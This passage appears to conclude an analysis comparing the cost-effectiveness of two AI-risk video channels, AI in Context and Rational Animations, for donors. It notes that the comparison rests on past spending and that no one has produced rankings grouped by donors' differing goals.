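AI in Context's lead over Rational Animations is the safest of the four conclusions, but it is based on past spending. It might not hold if the channels were compared by how many viewers took action or changed their minds, and neither channel has published those counts.

In Trazzi's thread, Nanda suggested estimating what a donation achieves under stated assumptions, and grouping donors by the assumptions they share. For videos, this would mean separate rankings for donors who want to introduce the public to AI risk, donors who want viewers to email politicians, and donors who want viewers to become researchers. Nobody has produced such rankings, and Chen said in April 2026 that Manifund had no more analyses of this kind on the way.
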